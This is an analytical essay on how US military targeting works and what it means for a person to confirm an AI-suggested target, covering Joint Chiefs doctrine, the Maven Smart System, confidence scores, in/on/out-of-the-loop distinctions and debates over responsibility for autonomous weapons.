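# Human Approval of AI-Suggested Military Targets

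## How a target becomes a strike and where AI enters

Armed forces now use software to find, rank and recommend targets, and most say that a person must approve each strike. Human confirmation means that a person explicitly accepts a target suggested by a machine before anyone uses force against it. Software that leaves this decision to people is a decision-support system, whereas an autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by an operator.

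US military leaders have repeatedly assured troops and the public that AI will not replace people as the final decision-makers on strikes, according to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. How much that assurance matters depends on what evidence the person approving a strike sees, in what form, and how much time they have left to review it. Earlier steps in the process determine most of this. The United States publishes much of its targeting doctrine, so its procedure is the easiest to follow.

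### A warehouse in the planned cycle

Suppose an analyst suspects that a warehouse on the edge of a town holds rockets. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the targeting manual for operations that involve more than one US service, describes how such a suspicion can lead to a strike. It divides targeting into six phases: the commander's objectives, target development, capabilities analysis, the commander's decision, execution, and assessment. Staffs often run several phases at once.

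The joint force commander, who leads all the services' forces in an operation, first issues guidance on what the attacks should achieve, which kinds of target take priority and who may validate them. If stopping rocket fire is a priority, the analyst can nominate the warehouse for development and open an electronic target folder, a set of linked pages holding the imagery, intelligence and legal notes on one target. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), the warehouse counts as a facility; the other types are individuals, equipment, organisations and "virtual" targets. Analysts then work out what the building does for the enemy, how soon the enemy could replace it, and which points on it a weapon would have to hit. Once the folder meets an intermediate standard, the warehouse goes on a list of candidate targets.

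At this point the commander may ask the intelligence agencies to vet the target, which means checking whether the building is what the folder describes. The Joint Chiefs reserve vetting for targets with a high risk of mischaracterisation or a possible civilian use, because vetting every target would overload the agencies. An agency's doubts do not restrict the commander's authority to attack.

Target validation is the formal check that follows. A board or similar body confirms that the candidate fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that govern when forces may fire). Three legal principles matter most:

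- Distinction: attackers may direct attacks only at military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- Proportionality: attackers must not proceed if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- Precaution: attackers must take feasible steps to verify the target and spare civilians, and must call off the attack if the target turns out to be unlawful.

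A warehouse is normally a civilian object. It becomes a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and its destruction offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". If fighters stored rockets there but moved them out last month, the warehouse may be a civilian object again, so the date of the evidence matters as much as its content.

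After validation, the warehouse goes on a target list, perhaps with restrictions on how forces may attack it. Hospitals, schools, embassies and other protected places are on a separate no-strike list. Weapons specialists then choose a munition, and certified staff estimate the collateral damage, meaning the harm to people and property around the target. The Joint Chiefs describe a repeatable method for this estimate but add that no one should decide whether to strike based on the numbers alone. If the expected damage exceeds a set threshold, the defence secretary or the president makes the decision.

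The staff judge advocate, a military lawyer, reviews the choice of target and the choice of force. Doctrine requires this lawyer to be immediately available to advise, but a named commander or delegate holds engagement authority, the power to order the attack.

In the planned cycle, the commander usually approves a list of targets. Staff combine nominations from the air, land and sea components into one prioritised draft, which the commander accepts, rejects or changes, normally after a briefing that summarises the plan. Orders then go to the units, whose planners and crews confirm that the target's location and identity still match the folder. After the strike, analysts assess the damage and recommend whether to attack again.

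For air attacks, the Joint Chiefs' illustrative timetable allows 72 hours from the commander's guidance to the start of the day's missions. A target's folder can be much older, because regional commands keep target databases for possible future wars. Target lists, the no-strike list and the text of the folders are stored in one national database, which continuously copies its records between hundreds of nodes, so outdated entries are copied along with correct ones. When the 2016 standards became public, Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, highlighted the Joint Chiefs' warning, printed in bold, that poor diligence in developing targets can in extreme cases bring "negative strategic repercussions" for the United States and its allies.

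### When the target will not wait

The procedure described so far is deliberate targeting, which deals with targets planned in advance. If a drone crew sees men carrying long crates into a building that is not on any target list, dynamic targeting applies instead. Such cases usually arise within the current 24-hour period of operations. The steps of dynamic targeting are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Intelligence staff detect the building, locate it precisely, identify it and keep it under watch. Operations staff then validate it, estimate the collateral damage and propose ways to attack, and whoever holds engagement authority decides.

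The legal standard is the same, but the Joint Chiefs accept that staff may describe such a target in less detail than they would in deliberate targeting. They publish no minimum time. When a single aircraft carries both the camera and the weapon, finding and fixing the target can happen almost together, and coordination and approval get shorter too. For the most urgent targets, the Joint Chiefs advise commanders to make as many decisions as possible beforehand. Some of the human judgment in a fast strike is therefore about a type of target, and the commander makes it before the specific target is found.

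Outsiders cannot tell how much of the slower procedure remains under this pressure, because the detailed manual, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), is under restricted distribution.

### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon (the US defence department, also styled the Department of War since 2025) founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. The problem at the time was that it had too many images to review. Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that the command had too few analysts for the information it collected and left much of it unused. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 2022 estimate by an executive at the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's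 images.

Google was an early partner in the project but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a company that specialises in combining data, took its place. The project produced the Maven Smart System, a map-based software program that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps did much to shape in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, calls it an "AI-based decision-support system" and reports that about 20 people using it matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 people. This compares an exercise with a war, and it measures efficiency rather than how often the 20 people chose correctly.

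Maven has grown quickly since then. A five-year contract in May 2024 was to bring the system to thousands of users at five of the military's major commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered that Maven become a programme of record, with a settled place in the budget. A Pentagon official put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran had begun (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands in October (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The Pentagon's AI chief said Maven had also replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

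Public information has not grown at the same rate. The Pentagon's AI office took over Maven in 2026 and has since become the Super Intelligence Office. In *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, Vincent (2026) reported that experts were urging the office to publish what its predecessor used to publish.

### What the software does at each step

If the warehouse appears in Maven at all, it probably first appears inside a yellow box. Computer-vision models search satellite images and drone video for objects that resemble those in their training data and draw a box around each match. An analyst then confirms or corrects the label.

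The system next merges data from different sources. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and placed them on one map, CSIS reports. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the project, recalled that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Merging may be the system's least controversial benefit, since a reviewer who can compare a radar track with a video can more easily notice when they conflict.

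Software that combines sources into one judgment can go wrong by treating related evidence as independent. Suppose 1 in 100 buildings like this one is a weapons store, so the odds are 1 to 99. An intercepted call is ten times as likely if the building is a store than if it is not, and so is an informant's report. If the two are independent, the software can multiply the odds by ten for each, giving 100 to 99, or about 50 per cent. If the informant was merely repeating the call, the second report adds nothing, and the true figure is about 9 per cent. Jesse Crifasi, a retired Army targeting officer writing for the Modern War Institute, describes a study that rejected a common technique, naive Bayes, because it treated speed, altitude and heading as unrelated.

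Software can also score a building or a person. Logistic regression, one of the methods Crifasi considers useful for setting priorities, gives each indicator a weight, adds up the weights and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Night deliveries might raise the warehouse's score, and a bakery's sign might lower it. The score measures how closely the warehouse resembles past cases that someone labelled as weapons stores, so any mistakes in those labels carry over into the score.

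Once targets have scores, they can be ranked. Maven also ranks the means of attack. When a user selects a target, the software lists the available aircraft or other weapons and compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can order the strike and watch the result on the same screen.

The newest layer is large language models, the technology behind chatbots. They can search documents, look for patterns across thousands of detections and draft possible courses of action. An official at the agency that analyses US satellite imagery credited them with a fivefold gain in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Crifasi doubts that a general-purpose model interprets military terms correctly. The Army, for example, distinguishes damaging a target from "destroying" it, which means stopping it from performing its main function for the rest of the mission. The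 Pentagon has begun to deploy models tuned for military use, which may partly address this concern. Anthropic's Claude powered Maven's language tools at first. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that, after a dispute over contract terms, officials planned to move all classified work to other models by October 2026.

In these accounts, the software leaves validation and legal review to people but speeds up almost every other step. Cases therefore reach reviewers faster, but each takes as long to review properly as before. Army leaders told Probasco they hoped to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed. If a cell of 20 people divided that work, with one person making each decision, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

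### Reading a confidence score

Detection software commonly attaches a number, called a confidence score, to each label. "Rocket launcher, 0.9" means a nine-in-ten chance that the box contains a rocket launcher only if the developers have calibrated the model and new images resemble the ones they used to check it. Calibrating the model includes checking that about nine in ten of the detections scored 0.9 were correct. A change in weather can be enough to make new images too different. The scores can then stay high while accuracy falls, so people have to notice the errors themselves. During Scarlet Dragon, soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse when conditions changed, and they worked with the developers to improve it.

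People also misjudge how reliable a flag is when real targets are rare. Suppose software flags 90 per cent of real weapons stores and wrongly flags 5 per cent of all other buildings. In a city of 10,000 buildings, 20 of them weapons stores, it will flag 18 stores and 499 other buildings, so only about one flag in 29 is right. A reviewer who has heard only that the software "finds 90 per cent" will trust each flag far too much. Calibration accounts for how rare weapons are in the test images, but those images are likely to contain a much higher proportion of weapons than a town does.

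A good score is still useful for deciding which boxes to look at first, but it cannot validate a target because it concerns only the label. The software may correctly label a building as a storehouse, with a score of 0.97, even though the rockets have been moved or a family lives in the back. The Joint Chiefs described the same problem with weather data in 2018. If software passes the data straight to a user, that user may not know how reliable they are or whether a forecaster has reviewed them, and may make a risky decision based on expired information. The Joint Chiefs classed automation in targeting as decision support and warned staff against "the temptation to rely on automation for targeting expertise".

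### Advice and autonomy

The same detection model could serve in a decision-support system or an autonomous weapon, depending on what happens after the detection. In Maven, a person has to select the target and order the strike. Ross Coffman, a retired general, described the autonomous version to Task & Purpose as one in which a sensor detects movement and the weapon fires. A landmine is a crude precursor. David Deptula, who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, distinguishes AI that supports the chain of steps leading to a strike from AI that controls it, and holds that commanders and operators must keep appropriate human judgment over the use of force.

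A system can stay on the permitted side of this line and still do much to determine who gets attacked. Suppose the warehouse is one of 300 candidates and the available aircraft can strike 120. Planners draw what doctrine calls a cut line across the prioritised list, and the targets above it are the most likely to be attacked. If software ranked the targets, moving the warehouse from 130th to 110th may matter more than anything the commander does later, even though only the commander approves the list. Planners never discuss a building that the detector missed. And an analyst who opens an image already labelled "weapons store" is checking an existing answer rather than working out what the building is.

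Human staffs shaped commanders' decisions in much the same way long before 2017. But a commander could ask the analyst why the warehouse stood at 110, and the Joint Chiefs expect the people who plan an attack to receive the reasoning behind the target's nomination. Whether anyone can explain a machine's ranking depends on the method. Crifasi describes a study that rejected random forests and generative adversarial networks because they could not provide a justification for their targeting solutions. Crifasi calls this a legal obstacle as well as a technical one, since commanders are accountable for necessity and proportionality. Yet Crifasi recommends deep learning for detection, though it is hardly more transparent. These positions are consistent only if the reviewer has some other way to check the output. A reviewer can check a box drawn around a truck by looking at the picture, but can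 check a building's place on a list only if the system also shows the evidence that put it there.

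## What counts as human confirmation

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, promised that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, what not to shoot and when. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, quote the promise at the head of their study of AI in military decisions. One officer could keep it by studying a single building for an hour, and another could keep it by pressing a key 200 times in a row. To tell the two apart, one has to ask four things about an approval:

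- What did the person approve: a name on a list, a target's status, or the attack itself?
- How much did one approval cover: a single target, a list, or every object of some kind in an area?
- What would have happened if nobody had acted: nothing, or the strike?
- Did the person have the information, the time and the power to refuse?

A person has fully confirmed a target when they approved that particular target for that attack, the strike would not have gone ahead without their approval, and they had a real chance to refuse. Many approvals meet only some of these conditions. Orders and software settings usually show what the approval covered and what would have happened without it. It is harder to establish whether the person had a real chance to refuse, which is a matter of degree.

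### A target, a list or a class

US rules for drone strikes once separated approving a target from approving an attack. The White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013) covered strikes on terrorism suspects outside the United States and outside active war zones. An agency could nominate a named person, lawyers and senior officials reviewed the intelligence, and the head of the agency or the president approved the name. Approving the name did not authorise a strike on any given day. Before an attack, the agency also needed near certainty that the person was present and that no non-combatants would be hurt, and it had to judge that capture was not feasible. The Intercept's *The Kill Chain* describes a military slide from the same month as the rules that shows a similar process, in which officials authorise a target first and the strike later. The White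 House (2017) has since replaced the 2013 rules.

People give approval at many stages before an attack. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes target selection in NATO doctrine as a series of filters. It begins when political leaders decide which kinds of target may be considered and ends when the crew positively identifies the target before attacking it. If a spokesperson says that a human approved the target, the approval could have come at any of these filters.

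Unlike a class of targets, a target list at least names each target. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2019), a paper from a British group that campaigns for public scrutiny of weapons, distinguishes applying force to a "where and when" from applying it to a "what". An artillery crew fires at a place and a time because a commander believes the target is there. A landmine explodes under whatever matches its target profile, the sensor readings that set it off, and the commander who laid it does not know who or what that will be. For a common type of anti-personnel mine, the profile is a weight of more than 10 kilograms, which a child matches as well as a soldier.

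Approving a class therefore means approving attacks on everything that matches the description, including things nobody had in mind. Article 36 argues that if a weapon finds targets by their engine heat, a commander who wants to hit armoured vehicles has to know that civilian cars match the profile too. An officer can also approve a class in decision-support software, for example by accepting every detection with a confidence score above 0.9.

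Approving a class of targets can also be a first step. The White House's 2013 rules allowed a plan to authorise types of target, such as explosives stores, but the agency still had to nominate each specific target and be nearly certain that it was there. Used this way, the class limits what people may attack. Without the second step, the machine chooses the individual object.

### Silence and refusal

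An unused veto does not count as confirmation, because the record looks the same whether the officer agreed with the machine or wasn't paying attention. Suppose one system strikes a warehouse only if an officer presses "approve", while another strikes it unless the officer presses "stop" within 20 seconds. If the officer is on the phone and presses nothing, only the second system strikes. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, rejects the second arrangement because an attack that proceeds unless someone intervenes undermines the legal presumptions that protect civilians. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) describe a variant in which a program selects and engages targets while a supervisor can override it and abort the attack. In that variant, the attack may already be under way when the supervisor intervenes.

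An explicit approval can mean just as little if the officer had no real way to refuse. Sharkey asks that the approver know the situation around the target at the time of the attack, be able to notice changes since planning, have time to deliberate, and be able to suspend the attack quickly.

The time for human approval is already getting short. In Breaking Defense's *Artificial Intelligence, Lawyers And Laws Of War*, General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, recalled that a lawyer always stood at the map when commanders discussed a strike. He expected that in a faster war they would not have even 30 seconds to do that. In the Army's Project Convergence exercise in 2020, software passed targets from satellite images to artillery in tens of seconds, compared with tens of minutes for the traditional process. A person still approved the computer-generated order before it went to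 the guns.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US policy group, wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Five seconds is enough time to read a label and press a button, but not to compare the label with the video or ask how old the video is.

More time helps little if the officer sees only the machine's conclusion, because verifying a target independently requires evidence to examine. According to the Brennan Center's *The Business of Military AI*, commanders and operators are generally supposed to verify AI-generated targets independently but may become too willing to defer to the software. And if refusing a target means calling a superior while approving it takes one click, the officer's power to refuse is mostly formal.

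### In, on and out of the loop

Officials and campaigners usually describe these arrangements in simpler terms. With a human in the loop, the system attacks nothing until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system proceeds by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, it selects and attacks targets without any human input. The labels cover what happens if nobody acts, and little else. Setting them beside the five levels of control that Sharkey distinguishes shows how much fits under one label:

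| Arrangement | Usual label | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | In the loop | No strike |
| Software lists targets and a person chooses among them | In the loop | No strike |
| Software picks a target and a person must approve it | In the loop | No strike |
| Software picks a target and a person has limited time to veto it | On the loop | Strike |
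| Software picks a target and attacks it | Out of the loop | Strike |

Sharkey considers deliberation by a person ideal and a choice from a list possibly acceptable, but rejects approval of a single target picked by software, because people tend to accept what a computer suggests. This rejection seems too sweeping. An officer who spends an hour with the full video of one suggested target is better placed to refuse it than an officer who has a minute to choose from a list of 50. Sharkey's levels mainly sort arrangements by who proposes the target and who makes the final decision, and within each level the approver may have a lot of time and evidence or almost none.

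In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues that the Pentagon should stop evaluating AI by whether a human is in, on or out of the loop. DiNapoli points out that the term appears nowhere in the department's policy, although its officials use it constantly. One problem is that nobody can say where the loop is. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process in question is driving the car, but on the loop if it is keeping a distance from the car ahead. For the same problem with weapons, DiNapoli cites Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former head of NATO, who considers a person who gives only the initial order to be out of the loop. The jurist James Baker holds that a human is always in the loop in some way, because a human wrote the code and chose to deploy the machine.

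The label also doesn't specify what the person must do. An operator who presses "fire" whenever a red light comes on is as much in the loop as one who weighs the evidence. DiNapoli gives the example of the C-RAM, an Army gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. A person certifies the target, but a former operator said that this person "just presses the button" and that even this was near the limit of human reaction times.

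Another objection to the loop metaphor is that it draws attention to the last person in the process and away from the people who designed and tested the system. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide. Civilian investigators later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. An officer who approves a wrong target on a confusing screen could likewise be blamed for an error that the design made more likely. DiNapoli also objects that the metaphor defines people by their position around a machine, when war is a human activity. This objection is weaker, because a better metaphor would not by itself change how anyone approves a strike.

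DiNapoli would replace the idea of a human in the loop with a version of meaningful human control, the standard that many states and campaigners prefer. In this version, control is generally meaningful if people can still understand and shape a system's outcomes. They can do so by designing and testing the system, operating it or supervising it, and less involvement at one stage calls for more at another. They don't have to repeat the machine's analysis, just as a conductor doesn't have to play every instrument, but the comparison holds only if the officer has some way to notice a wrong target, as a conductor can hear a wrong note.

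This is a reasonable test of whether people control a weapon, but it does not show whether anyone approved a particular target. DiNapoli accepts that control over a system does not imply control over each of its outcomes, so a well-tested C-RAM could pass the test even when it fires without a person at the controls.

### Five cases

Suppose a commander signs a list of 200 targets after a one-hour briefing, or 18 seconds per target. The signature confirms the order of priority and the decision to commit forces to the list, but not the evidence behind target 143, which the commander has probably seen only as a line in a summary. It also doesn't mean that anyone will attack target 143. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the cut line on such a list as an estimate of resources, which doesn't guarantee strikes on the targets above it or rule out strikes on others. Whether a person has confirmed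 target 143 therefore depends on the board that validated it beforehand and the crew that checks it afterwards. If the board worked from machine-written summaries and the crew checks only that the location matches, the target will pass through three human approvals without anyone examining the evidence.

When a base commander switches an air-defence gun to automatic mode, they give advance approval to fire on every object that meets the programmed criteria while the mode is on. The gun then fires unless someone stops it. The commander has confirmed a rule that anything in this airspace with a certain speed and path is a threat, but nobody confirms the individual targets.

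There are good reasons for such a rule, since rockets carry no passengers and waiting for approval could kill the people on the base. DiNapoli cites a count of at least 30 countries that use defensive systems with some autonomy. Murray asked whether a person could make 100 separate decisions against a swarm of 100 drones. At five seconds each, these would take one operator more than eight minutes. Americans for Responsible Innovation would exempt time-critical defences from its proposed minimum. Murray said a human has to be part of decisions that have lethal effects on people.

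The gun, however, matches targets to a profile, and a crewed aircraft may fit it, so a commander who gives standing approval needs to know what other aircraft are in the area. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Breaking Defense attributes the deaths to the batteries' automatic mode, while Sharkey cites them as an example of operators having too little time to use a veto. On either account, nobody with enough time to check had confirmed that the aircraft were hostile.

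In the next case, an officer approves a drone attack on a particular truck, but the drone loses its radio link on the way and its software picks a different truck. The officer confirmed only the first truck, so the second has no human confirmation even though a person approved the launch.

The case would be different if the officer had approved a class of target at launch, such as any enemy radar in a certain valley. Sari describes the Israeli Harpy drone, which works this way. It searches an area for radar signals, compares them with a library of known hostile ones and attacks a match without further human approval. The officer has confirmed the category and the area, but not the individual radar or who is standing next to it.

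Official definitions do not clearly separate the two situations. The Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which Sari quotes, includes weapons that engage "specific target groups" selected by an operator. A UN negotiating text of June 2026 similarly sets aside systems for which personnel determine "the specific target or group of targets". A person has approved each target only if "group" means particular radars, such as the six in these photographs, rather than any radar in the valley.

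Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that nobody can recall a drone once its link is lost. Whoever approves the launch should therefore know what the drone will do if it loses contact, such as turn back or continue the attack.

In the fourth case, a language model ranks 50 targets that a board has already validated, and an officer explicitly approves the top five. All five are valid targets, but it may be that nobody has confirmed that they matter more than the other 45. Sharkey warns that people tend to accept the top of a ranked list unless they have time and attention to deliberate. One way to test whether the officer confirmed the ranking is to ask what they would have done with the same targets in a different order. If they would have taken whichever five came first, they decided only how many targets to approve and left the choice of which ones to the model.

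DiNapoli considers a similar case, in which an analyst asks an AI platform for ten priority targets. The analyst words the request, but this gives only an illusion of control if the platform's developers do not understand how it generates the list. Even if they do, the officer given the top five still needs to know why the fifth target ranked above the sixth. Valid targets differ in how many civilians live nearby, so a poor ranking can lead to civilian deaths that a better one would have avoided.

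Finally, suppose an officer approves an attack on a building on Monday, families move in on Tuesday, and an aircraft strikes it on Thursday. On Monday the officer confirmed that the building was a lawful target and that the expected harm to civilians was acceptable. By Thursday the estimate of harm is wrong, and the building may no longer be a lawful target. This can happen without any unusual delay, because the illustrative timetable for planned air attacks runs to 72 hours and a target can be validated even earlier.

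The Joint Chiefs do provide for later checks. During execution, staff confirm, verify and validate planned targets again, which can lead to a change or cancellation. Intelligence agencies should also have another chance to raise concerns before the commander decides to attack, especially if considerable time has passed since validation. But a crew can complete some of these checks correctly and still fail to notice the families, because positive identification establishes only that this is the building in the folder.

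Under the White House's 2013 rules, each plan had to state how long its authority would last, and officials reviewed the approved names once a year to see whether the intelligence still supported them. Neither measure would have helped here unless the approval had expired before Thursday. The rules also required near certainty that no non-combatants would be hurt, which could have helped if someone had watched the building long enough to see who lived there. With an autonomous weapon, the approver may have no chance to look again after launch. Legal researchers whom Sari cites consider it an open question how long an assessment remains valid once such a weapon is active.

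## Delegating a task and abdicating a decision

A commander who has software search a week of drone video for trucks has delegated a task, much as if ten analysts had searched it. Many officers and officials hold that commanders may give machines as many such tasks as they like but must keep the decision to use force. A commander who signs the order but lets the machine's output settle that decision has still abdicated it. People state this principle in varying words in speeches, interviews and negotiations, rather than under a fixed name in a manual.

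### Who has stated it

The idea that people remain responsible for the jobs they delegate is older than military AI. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (Filler, 2026) takes it from Admiral Hyman Rickover, who told Congress in 1961, in testimony about radiation safety, that a person who delegates responsibility still has it. *AI in special operations will always have ‘a human in the loop’* (White and Schogol, 2026) traces a similar idea to a 1979 IBM manual, which said that a computer must never make a management decision because nobody can hold it accountable.

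Officials were applying the idea to weapons by the 2000s. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) put the question to the manager of a US Army robotics programme, who quickly insisted that a human operator would approve any decision to use lethal force. In September 2009 Robert Sparrow, Peter Asaro, Jürgen Altmann and Noel Sharkey founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (Asaro, 2012) quotes the committee's mission statement that machines should not be allowed "to make the decision to kill people". But in an Air Force roadmap quoted by the robotics news site Robohub, military planners expected people to move from being "in the loop" to "on the loop" as AI systems became able to make combat decisions without necessarily needing human input.

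According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), a group of governments negotiating at the UN agreed in 2019 that they cannot delegate human responsibility for obeying the law of war to machines. General Murray described a narrower limit in April 2021, covering only lethal effects on people. He was open to letting guns fire automatically at incoming drones, which have no one aboard. When the target is a person, he said, the algorithm "just makes a recommendation" and the soldier pulls the trigger, according to Breaking Defense.

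US commanders repeated the principle during the war with Iran. Admiral Cooper made his promise about final decisions in a video on 11 March 2026, according to Al Jazeera's *US military confirms use of advanced AI tools in war against Iran* (2026). New Kerala's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (2026) reports that he told a Pentagon briefing on 16 April that humans were "always in the loop in this process".

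The position of Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, is less clear. In April he told senators that AI and autonomy were entering special operations "at every level", including "the ability to project violence" (Nextgov, *SOCOM adding AI, autonomy ‘at every level,’ commander says*, 2026). On 19 May he told a conference that a human would always be in the loop and that machines "can't be held accountable" (Breaking Defense, *‘Have to be very careful’*, 2026). Yet AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) reported that he could see a future in which AI determines what to hit, as long as people are confident that it delivers violence only where they intend.

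Bradley's comparison of AI to a sling suggests how he might reconcile these remarks. A person using a sling decides to throw the stone and trusts it to hit what they aimed at. If this kind of trust is enough, a person could stay in the loop by releasing a reliable weapon, even one that picks its own target, whereas Murray's soldier decides more than whether to release a weapon.

The same slogan can therefore mean either that a person decides on each target or, more loosely, that a person decides to release a system whose behaviour they can predict. A US Army War College (2026) monograph leans towards the looser meaning. It urges the Pentagon to define appropriate human judgment for the whole engagement process rather than fixate on what an operator can do after activating an autonomous weapon.

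Some in the military reject both. In *Beyond Belief*, an essay for the same college, Hill and Gerras (2024) argue that moral objections should not limit the development of AI that makes lethal decisions independently, because such objections have a "dismal record" of keeping horrible weapons out of war. They may be right that the objections will fail, but that is no reason to think that handing over the decision would be right. They also acknowledge that the moral case against it may be compelling.

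### Judgment that rules cannot capture

One argument for the principle starts from what a decision to kill involves:

1. Deciding whether to attack someone requires a grasp of the situation, including what people intend and how much a given harm matters.
2. Nobody can write that understanding down as a complete set of rules.
3. Machines work only by rules or learned statistical patterns, so they lack it.
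4. A person therefore has to decide.

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) gives examples from ground combat, such as soldiers having to infer from behaviour and setting whether a child crouching by a road is playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Wood and Rebera (2026) point out in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that a machine may correctly identify a lawful target but miss reasons for not attacking it. For example, an enemy soldier bathing in a river is normally a lawful target, but many soldiers would hesitate to shoot.

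White and Schogol cite a case reported by the *Los Angeles Times*. Israeli AI-powered targeting systems tracked a 62-year-old man in Lebanon who had once fought for Hezbollah and by then had an administrative role rebuilding a village. A drone strike overseen by human operators killed him outside his family home. Tracking him was a task for software, but whether he should still be attacked depended on his present role and what the strike would achieve.

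Filler's best example for the claim about rules is proportionality. An algorithm can estimate the physical damage to a religious site but cannot evaluate the cultural or spiritual injury. No formula converts that injury and a military advantage into the same unit. Wood and Rebera add that if developers could codify such human abilities, they probably would have built them into the machine already.

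Even if judgment can't be written down as rules, a machine might still be able to learn it. Developers train machine-learning systems on examples instead of specifying what to do in every case, and the systems acquire some abilities, such as recognising a face, that nobody can state as rules.

The argument is more convincing as a claim about training. Wood and Rebera note that nobody can train a targeting system on every factor that might matter to a lethal decision. Filler imagines an algorithm that has learned to flag hostile behaviour in cities and then flags ordinary civilian life in the countryside. But the claim may weaken as systems improve, and it holds better in some settings than others. Ramos limits it to close ground combat and accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean.

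People also get these judgments wrong. In August 2009 Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were hurt, one by a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos immediately told the commander that it was "my decision and my responsibility".

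There was plenty of human judgment on that ridge. All the inputs agreed, and all were wrong. Ramos thinks software that compared sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, which is a good reason to give machines more tasks. The story gives less support to Ramos's further conclusion that a machine must never make the lethal decision, because the decision that failed was made by a human.

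Defenders of autonomous weapons, in Filler's account, argue that soldiers act out of fear, fatigue, anger and revenge, while a well-designed machine would follow the law in all circumstances. Filler replies that a machine that cannot seek revenge cannot recognise mercy either, and that it could follow every rule and still do something indefensible. This reply addresses the claim that machines would be more moral, but not the claim that they would hit the wrong target less often. Bo (2025) disputes the second claim in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, arguing against the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller that the comparison behind such predictions is flawed. Measured error rates would do more to settle this dispute than further argument about the nature of judgment.

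### Someone to answer for the dead

Sparrow's argument would still apply if machines became very accurate. It begins with an aircraft, run by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war-crimes charge. Sparrow asks who should face one here, and reasons roughly as follows:

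1. A war is just only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it.
2. The designers cannot fairly answer for what an autonomous machine does, because they built it to act independently.
3. The officer who ordered its use cannot fairly answer for acts that the officer did not control.
4. The machine cannot answer either, because nobody can punish it.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such machines in war.

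Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, calls Sparrow's argument the classic statement of the "responsibility gap". Sparrow argues that the least respect people owe an enemy is that someone be answerable for killing them. Killing them without anyone being answerable, in his view, treats them "like vermin", and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Responsibility also matters in practice because nobody can prosecute a war crime without identifying who committed it. Sparrow accepts that accidents sometimes leave nobody to blame, but objects to weapons that would typically do so.

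Several critics think the officer can still be held responsible. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, spreads responsibility through the military chain of command. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that someone could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does, in return for the prestige of holding the office. In Filler's view, a commander who sends an autonomous system against defined categories of target, within set limits, has delegated only the execution and remains responsible for the authorisation. People already blame whoever fires a missile, which has no intentions either.

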